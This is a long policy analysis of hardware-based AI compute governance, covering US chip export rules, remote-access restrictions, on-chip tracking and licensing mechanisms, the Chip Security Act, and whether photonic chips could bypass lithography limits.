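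The negotiated defence bill contains a different version of the AI OVERWATCH Act. Its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, summarised it in WBIW's *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA* (2026):

- It would ban exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Faisal reports that this means Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B300.
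- It would write the January 2026 H200 rule into law, so weaker chips would still need licences, and the Commerce Department couldn't give blanket approvals.
- Before approving a licence, the department would have to certify to Congress that the sale wouldn't reduce US supply or give unauthorised users remote access.

Congress would also have 30 days to block a licence, according to Faisal. Banks's summary has no numerical limits. If the bill adopts the January rule's limits, it is much looser than the House version, which would have covered the H20.

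The ban would change little at first, because the US government already refuses to license Blackwell chips for China. It would mainly stop the president from allowing their sale as a concession in a negotiation, as happened with design software in 2025.

### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally use chips that it couldn't import by renting them in another country. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the US government decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network wasn't an export. But companies with headquarters in China needed a licence to own advanced chips, wherever they put them, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in guidance issued in May.

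A rule that took effect on 19 November closes much of this gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes how it works:

1. A company needs a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.
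2. "Significant" means a combined TPP above 12 million, either in one data centre or across several that work together as a unit.
3. The rule also applies if the data centre's owner starts serving such customers later, even if the owner had no part in the original export.
4. Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they may face restrictions on future exports.

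Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s or 220 B300s. Running at 40% of peak speed for a year, either set of chips would do about 2 × 10²⁵ 8-bit operations, 4% of the number used to train Grok 4. The threshold is therefore low enough to matter for anyone training a large model.

A Chinese developer could still rent just under the limit from many separate data centres. That would be awkward for training, since chips working on the same model have to exchange data constantly, and data centres that share a workload may count as linked. Answering users' questions is easier to split up, because each site can run its own copy of the model without contacting the others. The rule will therefore probably restrict training more than it restricts running finished models.

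The rule also depends on what the supplier knows about the customer, and a Chinese company can rent through a subsidiary or a reseller. It covers any company whose ultimate parent is in China, but someone has to identify that parent. To make smuggling harder, the rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

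### Design software and know-how

Engineers need design software to place and connect billions of transistors, so a government that withholds the software can in principle stop a chip before it reaches a fab.

US controls on chip design software began in August 2022, when the United States started requiring licences to export software specially designed for developing chips with gate-all-around transistors. In these transistors, the gate that switches the current covers all four sides of the channel, compared with three in the fin transistors that SMIC makes. This reduces leakage and allows smaller transistors. TSMC uses gate-all-around transistors in its 2 nm process.

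Two years later it added the know-how for developing and producing them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions; Implementation of Controls on Advanced Technologies* (2024) requires a licence to send this technology to any country. Officials presume they will approve applications for close allies and refuse those for China. To avoid disrupting existing work, the rule lets companies continue joint projects with established partners in allied countries and keep Chinese staff they already employed, as long as they file annual reports.

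Both controls have probably had little effect so far on how many accelerators China has. SMIC's best process still uses FinFET transistors, and Chinese engineers can design for it without the restricted tools. The controls will matter more if SMIC tries to move to gate-all-around transistors.

In May 2025 the US government went much further and told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens that they needed licences to sell any design software to China. It dropped the requirement in early July as part of the rare-earths deal. Sales stopped for less than six weeks, which was too short to show what a lasting ban would do, because Chinese companies could keep using the software they had already installed and a chip takes a year or more to design.

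Huawei's experience is better evidence. It lost normal access to American design software after the United States put it on a trade blacklist in 2019. In the six years since, it has designed several generations of Kirin and Ascend chips without legal updates to that software. Outsiders don't know how much of this it did with old versions of American programs, unlicensed copies or Chinese replacements.

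Huawei said in 2023 that it and its Chinese partners had developed tools for designing chips at 14 nm and above. Empyrean, the largest Chinese supplier, is strong in software for analogue circuits and display panels but has had gaps in its tools for large digital chips. Those gaps matter most in the final checks before production, because a set of masks for an advanced chip costs millions of dollars and a missed error can waste months. Engineers are therefore reluctant to trust a program that hasn't already worked on a similar chip.

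AI is likely to weaken these controls. AI agents can write and test code, including the code that describes digital circuits and the code of the design programs themselves. Google has used an AI system called AlphaChip to arrange blocks on its TPUs, although outside researchers have disputed whether it beats conventional tools. A Chinese supplier of design software also needs measurements of how transistors behave on a particular manufacturing process. AI can't generate those measurements, but SMIC has them for its own processes and has a strong incentive to share them. A software ban that began now might delay Chinese designers by a few years, but the delay would probably be shorter the longer the United States waits.

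### Could the whole world adopt a ceiling?

Export limits only affect where a chip may go, whereas a worldwide ceiling would stop anyone from making chips above a certain performance. Burns (2024), in *Putting Speed Limits on Silicon Chips*, proposes a similar limit on how densely manufacturers may pack transistors. His main concern is energy use, but he argues that a limit would also lower costs and open the market to new companies.

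Limiting transistor density is a poor way to slow AI. Apple's A17 Pro, a phone chip from 2023, has about 180 million transistors per mm², while Nvidia's H100, an AI accelerator, has 98 million. A limit of 100 million per mm² would ban the phone chip but allow the H100.

A ceiling on TPP would at least target the right chips, but developers could join weaker chips together. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that current export controls cannot prevent this. About 11 chips at a ceiling of 4,800 TPP would match the arithmetic performance of one B300. Total output might hardly fall, because a per-chip ceiling doesn't reduce the number of wafers or the amount of memory available.

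#### The energy penalty

Joining weak chips wastes energy, but the amount depends on why they are weak. The H20 draws up to 400 watts and uses 3.8 times as much power per unit of TPP as an H100, because it is a large chip that is mostly switched off. Nvidia's L4, a small accelerator designed to be efficient, draws 72 watts for a TPP of about 1,940. On paper, eight L4s nearly match an H100's TPP and use less power.

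The L4s fall behind the H100 when they have to work together, because they exchange data at about 64 GB a second, compared with 900 for the H100, and their combined memory is slower. Huawei's CloudMatrix has better links but uses more electricity. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that it had 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's 72-chip rack and used 3.9 times the electricity, or 2.3 times as much per operation. Part of that difference comes from SMIC's and TSMC's older manufacturing processes, so it overstates how much extra electricity is needed to join chips.

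Even a large increase in electricity use might not deter a developer. A 700-watt accelerator running all year uses about 6,100 kWh, which costs $490 at 8 cents per kWh. If the chip costs $25,000 and lasts four years, tripling its electricity use raises the combined yearly cost of the chip and its power by about 15%. Finding enough grid capacity could be a bigger obstacle than paying for the power.

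#### Limiting density or links instead

A worldwide limit on performance density would be much harder to get around. The B300 has a density of about 34, so under a limit of 3.2, chips would need more than ten times as much advanced silicon to do the same arithmetic. Making 850,000 B300s a month takes about 48,000 wafers, as calculated earlier, so providing the same computing power under the limit would take around 500,000. TSMC was finishing only 192,000 a month on that family of processes at the end of 2025. Even if AI companies bought every one, they would get less than 40% of that computing power, and phone and PC makers would get nothing. A density limit could therefore slow AI considerably, but it would also do great harm to everyone else who relies on advanced chips.

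A ceiling on link speed would do less damage, because phones and gaming PCs don't need fast links to thousands of other chips. It would also make joining weak chips less useful. DeepSeek's success with the H800 suggests that cutting link speed by a little over half is not enough, since engineers can rearrange the work to send less data. A much lower ceiling might limit training, but it would do little to limit the use of models small enough to run on one or two chips.

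#### Gaming cards

Any ceiling on a chip's arithmetic performance has to account for gaming graphics cards, which use the same kind of processor as AI chips. Nvidia's RTX 4090, released in 2022, has a TPP of about 5,300. Export rules therefore covered it, so Nvidia made a version for China, the RTX 4090D, with a TPP of about 4,700. It takes between three and four RTX 4090Ds to match the arithmetic performance of one H100.

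The RTX 4090, a gaming card, is awkward to use for AI because it has only 24 GB of memory and no fast links to other cards, but workshops in China have refitted it with 48 GB for use in servers. If a worldwide limit on chip designs exempted gaming cards, AI developers would buy them, but including them would restrict a product that millions of people own.

#### Designs as files

A finished chip design is a set of files that people can copy or steal, and a treaty couldn't erase engineers' knowledge of how to design fast chips. Some useful designs are already public. Nvidia released a small AI accelerator called NVDLA as open source in 2017, and the basic layout of a matrix unit dates from the 1970s.

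Chip design files are of little use without a fab. Engineers fit a layout to one manufacturing process, and moving it to another means redoing much of the physical design. A government enforcing a ceiling would do better to check what fabs make than to search for files.

The United States already does a version of this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2025 rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, requires fabs to presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted AI chip. One way to overcome the presumption is for a trusted packaging company to confirm that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The November 2026 rule narrowed the ways to overcome it. A packaging company can check a transistor count without knowing what the chip is for or trusting the designer's performance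 figures. But the check works only at companies that follow US rules, and SMIC has no reason to apply it.

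## Controls built into the chips

Export rules apply when a company sells or ships a chip. Once a distributor in another country has the chip, the US government has few ways to find out where it goes next. A control built into the chip would keep working after the sale. It could show where the chip is, stop the chip when a licence runs out, limit which other chips it works with, or report what the chip is doing.

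### How many chips are smuggled

According to CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), the diversion of chips to China is indisputable, but its exact volume is unknown. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents, mentioned earlier, is very uncertain.

A single smuggling case can be large. Wccftech reported an allegation that $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips went to China in a scheme involving the server maker Supermicro and fake servers. At $30,000 to $40,000 per accelerator, that would be roughly 60,000 to 85,000 chips.

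Epoch AI's median of 660,000 H100s is enough to matter for frontier AI. Running at 40% of peak speed, that many chips would need about 11 days to do as many operations as Grok 4's training run. But smuggled chips are spread among many owners, who couldn't easily use them together.

### Finding a chip by signal delay

The main proposal for detecting smuggling is to time how long a chip takes to answer a message. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer proves that the chip is nearby. The check works like this:

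1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, to make sure the right chip answered, and measures the time taken.
4. It then calculates the furthest the chip could be:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time / 2

Light travels 300 km per millisecond, and a signal must go to the chip and back, so each millisecond of delay allows for at most 150 km of distance. Suppose a company has a licence to use a chip in southern Malaysia. If a server in Singapore gets an answer from the chip in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 750 km of Singapore. An answer from Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, would take at least 13 milliseconds because it is about 2,000 km away.

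A slow answer is harder to interpret because signals in optical fibre travel at only about two thirds of the speed of light, cables rarely run straight, and network equipment adds delays. A chip that takes 30 milliseconds to answer could be in China or on a congested network in Malaysia. It is also harder to rule out a country from just across its border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a server there would need an answer within a millisecond to rule China out. The former engineer Tim Fist told reporters that the method could identify a chip's country, according to TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China*, but whether it can will depend on the country and the distance to the nearest server.

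Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. CSET expects a "feasible but non-trivial" cost. It also wants inspectors to follow up on suspicious results, which may well cost more than the servers. CSET recommends making one organisation responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales, and having an independent company run the servers.

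Nvidia has started using a version of this. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool verifies the identity and location of Nvidia's products so that the US Commerce Department can audit them. A smuggler won't run it, but if chips disappear from a company that does, investigators will know who had them last.

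Location checks can only help deny chips to particular countries. They do nothing to slow AI worldwide, and they don't reveal who is using a chip over the internet.

### Licences that expire

A chip with a usage licence would work only while it had a recent authorisation, which the issuer could refuse to a smuggler or to everyone. Ansari describes a proposal from the research organisation RAND in which a chip without a valid licence would drop to 1% of its normal speed. Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock, so part of the idea has a commercial precedent.

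James Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes a version meant to survive attacks by people who have the chip in their hands. Instead of one lock, each accelerator would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Every block would control some simple but essential job, such as routing data, and would do it only with permission:

1. The block generates a random 128-bit number and sends it out, probably through the chip's owner, to the authoriser.
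2. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence for that number with its private key.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuitry, and checks that the licence matches its number.
4. If both are right, the block adds to its usage allowance. Every operation it performs reduces the allowance by one.
5. At zero, the block stops doing its job. The allowance also goes back to zero whenever the chip loses power.

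The chip has to stop by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is offline in an unknown place. The random numbers prevent an owner from reusing an old licence. If a million chips each had 10,000 blocks, and each block needed two licences a day, the blocks would use about 36 trillion numbers in five years. The chance of a new number matching any of those is about 1 in 10²⁵.

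The blocks would take up little space. Petrie estimates that each would need 40,000 transistors, mostly to check signatures, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari thinks this estimate is too low once designers add protection against tampering. Even if each block needed ten times as many, they would use only about 5% of the chip's transistors.

Petrie evaluates the design on paper, by listing possible attacks and a defence against each. He mainly aims to stop a secret billion-dollar project from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. Stopping a government with its own chip laboratories would be harder, and he treats that as an ambition. He suggests putting several kinds of block in the same chip, including some that don't rely on cryptography, in case one method has a flaw. He hasn't built or tested a block, and he leaves open who would decide which chips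 get licences.

Much of the security would depend on the authoriser. Anyone who stole its private key could issue unlimited licences, and if every copy of the key were lost, all the chips would eventually stop. Petrie suggests keeping backups in several places and requiring several parties to sign together. He would also make licences last for days so that a network failure wouldn't shut down a data centre, but a stolen chip would then keep working for days as well.

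Some data centres stay off the internet for security, and their owners may object to sending any data out. Petrie estimates that each chip would send out about 10 kB, but if 10,000 blocks each sent a 16-byte number, the total would be 160 kB. Either amount is small enough to carry out on a memory stick.

#### Capping the work a chip does

Because the allowance counts operations, a licence could also limit how much computing a chip does. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes such limits in its plan for a global "pause button" on large training runs, but acknowledges that not all of the hardware controls in the plan are ready to deploy.

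A cap on the number of operations each chip can perform can't easily single out large training runs. A run of 10²⁶ operations on 100,000 chips takes 10²¹ operations per chip, which an H100 can do in six days at full speed. A cap low enough to stop that run would also stop someone who used a single chip for a week. To tell them apart, the authoriser would have to know which chips were working together.

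### Limits on links between chips

The "fixed set" proposal would keep chips from working together in large numbers by letting each chip exchange data at full speed only with an approved group of other chips. Links outside the group would be very slow. Ansari mentions a limit of 1 GB a second, compared with 900 GB a second over the H100's fastest links. Unlike the ceiling on link speed discussed earlier, this would leave small groups of chips as fast as they are now.

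Training methods that need less communication are making limits on communication speed less useful. Sending a 140 GB update, enough for a model with 70 billion weights, over a 1 GB/s link takes 140 seconds. Doing that after every training step, which may last only a few seconds, would slow training severely. But the developers of INTELLECT-1, a model trained on machines in different parts of the world, synchronised the machines only once every 38 minutes. At that rate, the 140 seconds would add about 6% to the training time. Developers have trained models of up to 10 billion weights in this way. It isn't clear that the method works as well for the largest models, and Ansari found no analysis of how low the limit would have to be to prevent frontier training.

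### Reports on what a chip is doing

The H100 already counts its operations, memory reads and data transfers. Software can use measurements like these to guess what a chip is working on. Ansari cites a test in which a classifier identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model.

That accuracy would still produce many false alarms. Suppose 100 of 1,000 jobs are AI training, and the classifier correctly labels 95% of training jobs and 95% of other jobs. It would flag 95 training jobs and 45 others, so about a third of its alarms would be false. Nobody has systematically tested it against users who disguise their work.

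A stronger kind of report would let an inspector check a developer's account of a training run:

1. During training, the chips regularly save copies of the model's weights.
2. They calculate a short digital fingerprint of each copy and send it to the inspector, who can't reconstruct the model from it.
3. Later, the inspector picks a few stretches of the run and repeats them from the saved copies, on computers that both sides trust.
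4. If the results match the fingerprints, the developer probably did the training it declared.

This check could show that a developer had reported a training run honestly, but it wouldn't reveal training on undeclared chips. Researchers also haven't yet proved that a developer couldn't pass it with a false report.

### What is ready, and what a treaty would need

Ansari rated 20 ways of governing AI hardware in April 2026. The ones that are ready now mostly work outside the chip, such as billing records from cloud companies, electricity monitoring, export controls and inspections. The on-chip mechanisms are less advanced:

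| Mechanism | Readiness in April 2026 | Best use between governments |
|---|---|---|
| Location checks in software | Needs engineering but no basic research | A deal between two rivals |
| Signed reports of the software a chip is running | Exists commercially, but not secure against a hostile owner | A deal between two rivals |
| Tamper-resistant counting of operations | Needs research | A treaty among many countries |
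| Checkable records of training | Needs research | A treaty among many countries |
| Off-switches | Needs research | A treaty among many countries |
| Training that several governments must approve | An idea only | A treaty among many countries |

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence has since advanced location checks, at least for customers who cooperate. But the mechanisms that hostile governments would most need for a treaty are the furthest from ready, which makes an early treaty difficult. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, followed by four years for the new chips to spread. If work began in early 2027, the chips would have spread by some time between mid-2032 and early 2035. Ansari expects chipmaking to become too widespread for such requirements to work between 2032 and 2036.

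Four years may be too long for the second stage. If the world's AI compute kept tripling every year, as it did in 2025, chips without the new features would make up a third of the total after one year and a ninth after two.

Governments would also have to agree on who controls the licences. If every government had to approve them, any one of them could shut down everyone's chips by refusing. If a majority were enough, the minority would have to trust its rivals not to shut down its data centres. A country that could buy or make chips that run without a licence would have a strong reason to do so.

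### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is considering a much more modest requirement. Reuters reported in May 2025 that Representative Bill Foster wanted rules to track exported chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. The resulting bill, the Chip Security Act, concentrates on tracking. A House committee approved it 42–0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that the negotiated 2027 defence bill includes it.

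Representative Bill Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a version in June that would have worked as follows:

- Within a year of the act becoming law, the Commerce Department would require exported AI data-centre chips to have a way of verifying that nobody had diverted them to a banned destination.
- The department could accept on-site audits, regular statements from a trusted company that kept control of the chips, or location checks by signal delay.
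- It could make companies report failed checks and signs of tampering, and could keep a record of where each exported chip was and who was using it.
- After two years it would report on stronger mechanisms, and it could require them within another two.
- It could waive the requirements if they put too much of a burden on US companies competing with foreign chips that lacked such mechanisms.

On that timetable, a law passed in December 2026 would bring in the first checks by December 2027, and stronger ones perhaps as late as December 2030. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the original bill set the first deadline at 180 days. She also objects that "periodic" audits could be predictable, which would let a company move chips before inspectors arrive. The Commerce Department could prevent this by requiring surprise visits. It should also make inspectors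 test the chips, because a fake server might fool someone who only counted machines, but it couldn't sign a message with a real chip's key.

### Nvidia's objections

When Congress took up the issue in May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed out that one of Nvidia's systems weighed nearly two tonnes. But on 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips, as *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) recounts.

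The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster says Nvidia representatives told him, though never in writing, that the company could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment on his account. Its decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, but it is still fair to call tracking untested against owners who try to cheat.

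Nvidia has also argued that a built-in kill switch would give hackers a way to disable chips and would make customers distrust American technology. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in the H20, and Nvidia said there were none. This is a good argument against mandatory kill switches but a weak one against the June version of the act, which doesn't direct the Commerce Department to require kill switches, limits on where a chip will run, or location checks that need hardware changes. A chip can sign a message and send it back without giving anyone the power to turn it off.

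### Old chips, other makers and tampering

Engineers can't add security blocks to a finished chip. Software can be added later, and the H100 already has the secret keys that a location check needs, but the owner has to install the software and keep the chip connected, and smugglers won't do either. The hundreds of thousands of chips already in China would therefore keep working, and unlocked chips would probably become more valuable if new ones needed licences.

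A country that makes its own accelerators can leave the controls out. No American law can make Huawei put an off-switch in an Ascend chip, and Huawei's output is growing. Under a treaty, inspectors could take apart a random sample of chips to check for the controls. If 1% of chips lacked them, a sample of 300 would include at least one such chip 95% of the time. Inspectors would find it much harder to detect a subtle flaw that the maker had designed into every chip, because they would have to spot it among tens of billions of transistors.

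Anyone who owns a chip can also try to tamper with it. Existing security features in accelerators mainly protect cloud customers from one another and weren't designed to stop an owner with a laboratory. Petrie's design requires an attacker to defeat thousands of blocks on every chip without damaging the circuits beside them. Ansari describes a design that puts a single supervising processor in a sealed case, which erases the processor's keys if someone opens it. A single processor is easier to protect, but one successful attack on it defeats the whole control.

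No design is likely to keep out a determined government forever, but Ansari argues that a design is good enough if unlocking chips costs companies and criminals more than obeying the rules, and if tampering by a government leaves traces that inspectors can find. If a rival needs hundreds of thousands of accelerators, the cost of unlocking each one matters more than whether a laboratory can unlock a few.

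## Photonic and other analogue chips

Lithography controls, performance limits and on-chip mechanisms all target digital chips, which represent numbers as ones and zeros using billions of tiny transistors. An analogue chip represents a number as a physical quantity, such as the current in a wire or, in a photonic chip, the brightness of a light beam. Photonic parts are hundreds of times larger than transistors, so a fab can print them with much older machines. If photonic chips could run large AI models, a country without EUV might get around its lithography limits.

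### How light does the arithmetic

Running an AI model consists mostly of multiplying lists of inputs by grids of weights. A photonic chip can do this in five steps:

1. A digital-to-analogue converter turns each input number into a voltage.
2. A modulator uses the voltage to set the brightness of a laser beam. For an input of 0.8, it lets 80% of the light through.
3. The beam passes through a part that represents a weight. One common kind, the Mach–Zehnder interferometer, splits the beam in two, delays one half and recombines them. Waves that arrive in step add up, and waves that arrive out of step cancel. The share of light that gets through is cos²(φ/2), where φ is the delay expressed as an angle, so a delay of 90° multiplies the beam by 0.5 and a delay of 120° multiplies it by 0.25.
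4. Several beams fall on one detector, which produces a current proportional to their total brightness. With inputs of 0.8 and 0.6 and weights of 0.5 and 0.25, it reads 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.55.
5. An amplifier strengthens the current, and an analogue-to-digital converter turns it back into a number.

Brightness can't be negative, so designers represent negative weights with pairs of detectors and subtract one reading from the other.

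The method becomes more attractive as the grid grows, because a chip with N inputs and N outputs does N² multiplications in one pass but needs only 2N converters. An 8 × 8 grid does 4 multiplications per converter, and a 128 × 128 grid does 64.

### Lightmatter's processor

The American company Lightmatter built the most capable photonic processor so far, which its engineers described in *Nature* in April 2025 (Ahmed, Baghdadi and colleagues, *Universal photonic artificial intelligence acceleration*). According to Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer*, it does 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second on 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of optical power. The package contains six chips, with 50 billion transistors and a million photonic components. Each of its four photonic cores handles a 128 × 128 grid, so that speed works out to 500 million passes a second.

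Light carries the inputs across the chip, but electronic circuits at the detectors apply the weights and add up the results. Despite the "16-bit" label, the analogue circuits don't have to distinguish 65,536 levels, because blocks of numbers share a scale factor.

The processor ran an image classifier (ResNet), a language model from 2018 (BERT) and a program that learned to play Atari games. Liu, Hua and colleagues (2026) report in *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* that, on one set of small images, the processor reached 97.8% of the accuracy of 32-bit digital arithmetic without retraining. It did much worse on questions in natural language, with just under 30% of a conventional processor's accuracy, according to heise online's *First light processors operate AI efficiently*. Even the larger version of BERT has only 340 million weights, about 200 times fewer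 than a 70-billion-weight model.

The table compares the processor with Nvidia's GPUs, using the peak speed of their matrix units.

| Chip | Process | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | Watts | Trillion per second per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 12 nm | 125 | 300 | 0.42 |
| A100 (2020) | 7 nm, no EUV | 312 | 400 | 0.78 |
| Lightmatter (2025) | 12 nm control chips | 65.5 | 80 | 0.82 |
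| H100 (2022) | 4 nm-class, EUV | 989 | 700 | 1.4 |
| B300 (2025) | 4 nm-class, EUV | about 2,250 | about 1,100 | about 2.0 |

The B300 is about 34 times as fast as Lightmatter's processor and two and a half times as efficient. The GPUs' wattage also includes their memory stacks, which Lightmatter's six-chip package doesn't have.

The A100 is the more relevant comparison for lithography because TSMC made it without EUV. It matches the photonic processor's efficiency at almost five times the speed, so a country that can already make 7 nm chips with DUV would gain little from Lightmatter's design. A country limited to 12 nm might gain more, since the processor is about twice as efficient as the V100, though only half as fast.

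Mario Chemnitz, a photonics researcher in Jena who didn't work on the processor, was more favourable. He told heise online that it was three times as fast as an A100, ten times as efficient, and comparable in performance to an H100. The speed comparisons fit the GPUs' ordinary 32-bit circuits, which perform about 20 trillion operations a second on the A100 and 67 trillion on the H100, but AI developers mostly use the GPUs' matrix units, which are far faster. Chemnitz also said Lightmatter had disclosed too little for outsiders to judge the technology conclusively.

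A second company, Lightelligence, published a description of its PACE processor at the same time. PACE has a 64 × 64 grid and a 28 nm control chip, and finishes a pass in 3 nanoseconds. Dumé (2025), in *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers*, reports that PACE solved one kind of optimisation problem 500 times faster than the best GPU systems. That speed helps with problems that need many short steps in a row, including some in logistics, but PACE hasn't run a large language model.

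### What Q.ANT has installed

Q.ANT, a German company, sells photonic processors that plug into ordinary servers. Trumpf, which makes the lasers for ASML's EUV machines, spun it off in 2018. Supercomputing centres in Munich and Jülich run Q.ANT's second-generation processors, and in May 2026 Q.ANT announced its first commercial orders, through the cloud company IONOS.

Most of the performance figures come from Q.ANT itself. The company's press release, *Q.ANT Runs Generative AI On Photonic Hardware* (Photonics Online), gives a target of 30 times the energy efficiency of classical processors. The target covers only matrix operations "at the photonic circuit level", so it excludes the energy used by the converters, the memory and the host computer.

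Peddie's *Remember optical computing?* gives two accounts of a 50-fold improvement for Q.ANT's chip, first as the Munich centre's comparison with conventional electronics, then as the gain over Q.ANT's own first generation. The second is probably right because it is more detailed, citing 25 times the speed on ResNet-18 and a sixth of the energy use. If so, the figure doesn't show how the chip compares with a GPU. The chip draws 30 watts, compared with 700 to 1,000 for an Nvidia accelerator, but it is more efficient only if it does more than 3% to 4% of the GPU's work in the same time.

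In June 2026 Q.ANT ran an image generator and a forecasting model on its hardware. In November it unveiled a new version that performs Fourier transforms directly in light, breaking a signal into waves of different frequencies. Photonics Online's *Q.ANT Unveils NPU Gen 2+* describes a demonstration in which the new chip and an AMD GPU shared the work of running a language model, with Fourier transforms replacing an attention layer, the part that relates words to one another. Q.ANT's chief executive has acknowledged that running language models on its chips isn't yet worthwhile. The company plans to sell systems that include the new version in late 2027.

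Q.ANT makes its chips in Stuttgart on equipment from the 90 nm era, which is more remarkable than their speed. The company spent €14 million on new machinery and processes, about a fourteenth of the price of one EUV machine. The line can start 1,000 wafers a year, enough for 50,000 to 60,000 chips.

### What holds photonic processors back

#### Converting to light and back

*A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing* (Brückerhoff-Plückelmann, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2025) estimates the energy used by every part of the chain. An 8-bit converter distinguishes 256 levels and uses about 15 femtojoules (15 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules) per level for each sample. At a billion samples a second, that comes to about 4 milliwatts. The amplifier behind each detector needs another 30 milliwatts.

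A 100 × 100 grid would therefore use about 3.8 watts on converters and amplifiers to do 20 trillion operations a second, or 5.3 trillion per watt before counting the laser or memory. Running it ten times faster would raise this to about 10 trillion per watt, because the amplifiers would use little extra power. But many designs give each input its own colour of light, and faster signals need more widely spaced colours. At that speed, chips that store weights in microrings, tiny loops that each respond to one colour, would have room for only about 40 inputs in the standard telecom band. The power used by the converters and amplifiers would then be spread over fewer operations, and efficiency would fall to about 4 trillion per watt.

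Small grids are far less efficient. Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues (2026), in *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor*, built a chip with nine inputs and three outputs that both multiplies and adds in light. They estimate its efficiency at 0.022 trillion operations per second per watt, using a projected power figure. Nvidia's H200 reaches about 2.8 at 8 bits without skipping zeros, almost 130 times as much.

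#### Noise and precision

Every disturbance in an analogue circuit changes the answer, whereas a digital circuit can ignore small disturbances because it only has to distinguish a one from a zero. Meyer and colleagues' chip had an average error of 19% when it did each calculation once. Averaging four repeats cut that to 11%, at a quarter of the speed, and no amount of averaging got it much below 3%. The chip recognised 98% of handwritten digits but only 72% of a sample of small colour photographs.

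The energy a converter uses for each conversion is roughly proportional to 2ᵇ, where b is the number of bits, so each extra bit roughly doubles it. A 12-bit conversion takes about 16 times as much energy as an 8-bit one. The trend towards 4-bit arithmetic in AI therefore helps photonics, but it also helps GPUs.

Weak light makes noise worse. Each interferometer loses about 5% of the light that enters it, and in a mesh with 100 inputs a beam may have to pass through 101 interferometers, which would leave only 0.5% of the light. A stronger laser can make up for this, but lasers mounted on silicon turn only about 9% of their electricity into light. Temperature also shifts the settings of photonic components, so Lightmatter had to stabilise each of its million components.

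#### Component size

A microring that holds one weight takes up about 900 µm², enough space for some 88,000 transistors at the H100's density. Better lithography can't shrink it much because the ring has to guide light with a wavelength of about 1,550 nm. *Approaching physical limits of latent dimensionality in optical computing* (Zhao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that photonic processors typically take up about 100 times the area of analogue electronic ones with grids of similar size.

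Zhao and colleagues also worked out how densely such processors could pack their inputs. They designed one that comes close to the limit, with 65 inputs in an area of 20.6 × 44.8 µm. But its etched pattern fixes the weights, so it can do only one task.

Photonic chips can make up some of the difference by running faster and sending several colours of light through the same component. Lightmatter's cores still do only 0.047 trillion operations a second per mm², compared with 1.2 trillion for the H100 at 16 bits.

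#### No optical memory

Nobody has a practical way to store billions of numbers as light. Many photonic chips set each weight with a small heater, which uses power for as long as it holds the setting. Holding a model's 70 billion weights this way would take 140 megawatts, at 2 milliwatts per heater, and 63 square metres of silicon.

Materials that switch between two solid forms can hold a weight without power. But in *Programmable photonics enabled by ferroionic two-dimensional materials*, Dushaq, Tamalampudi and colleagues (2026) point out that these materials offer at most a few settings and wear out with repeated switching. They propose a crystal with mobile copper ions that could hold many more settings, but the most stable ones are slow to change and may vary between devices.

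A photonic chip has to load a few weights at a time from ordinary electronic memory. Meyer and colleagues' prototype takes 62 milliseconds to load 27 weights. At that rate, loading a 70-billion-weight model once would take about five years. Slow control electronics cause most of that delay, and Lightmatter's electronic weights avoid it. But even a perfect optical core would spend much of its time waiting for data when generating text, because of the memory wall described earlier.

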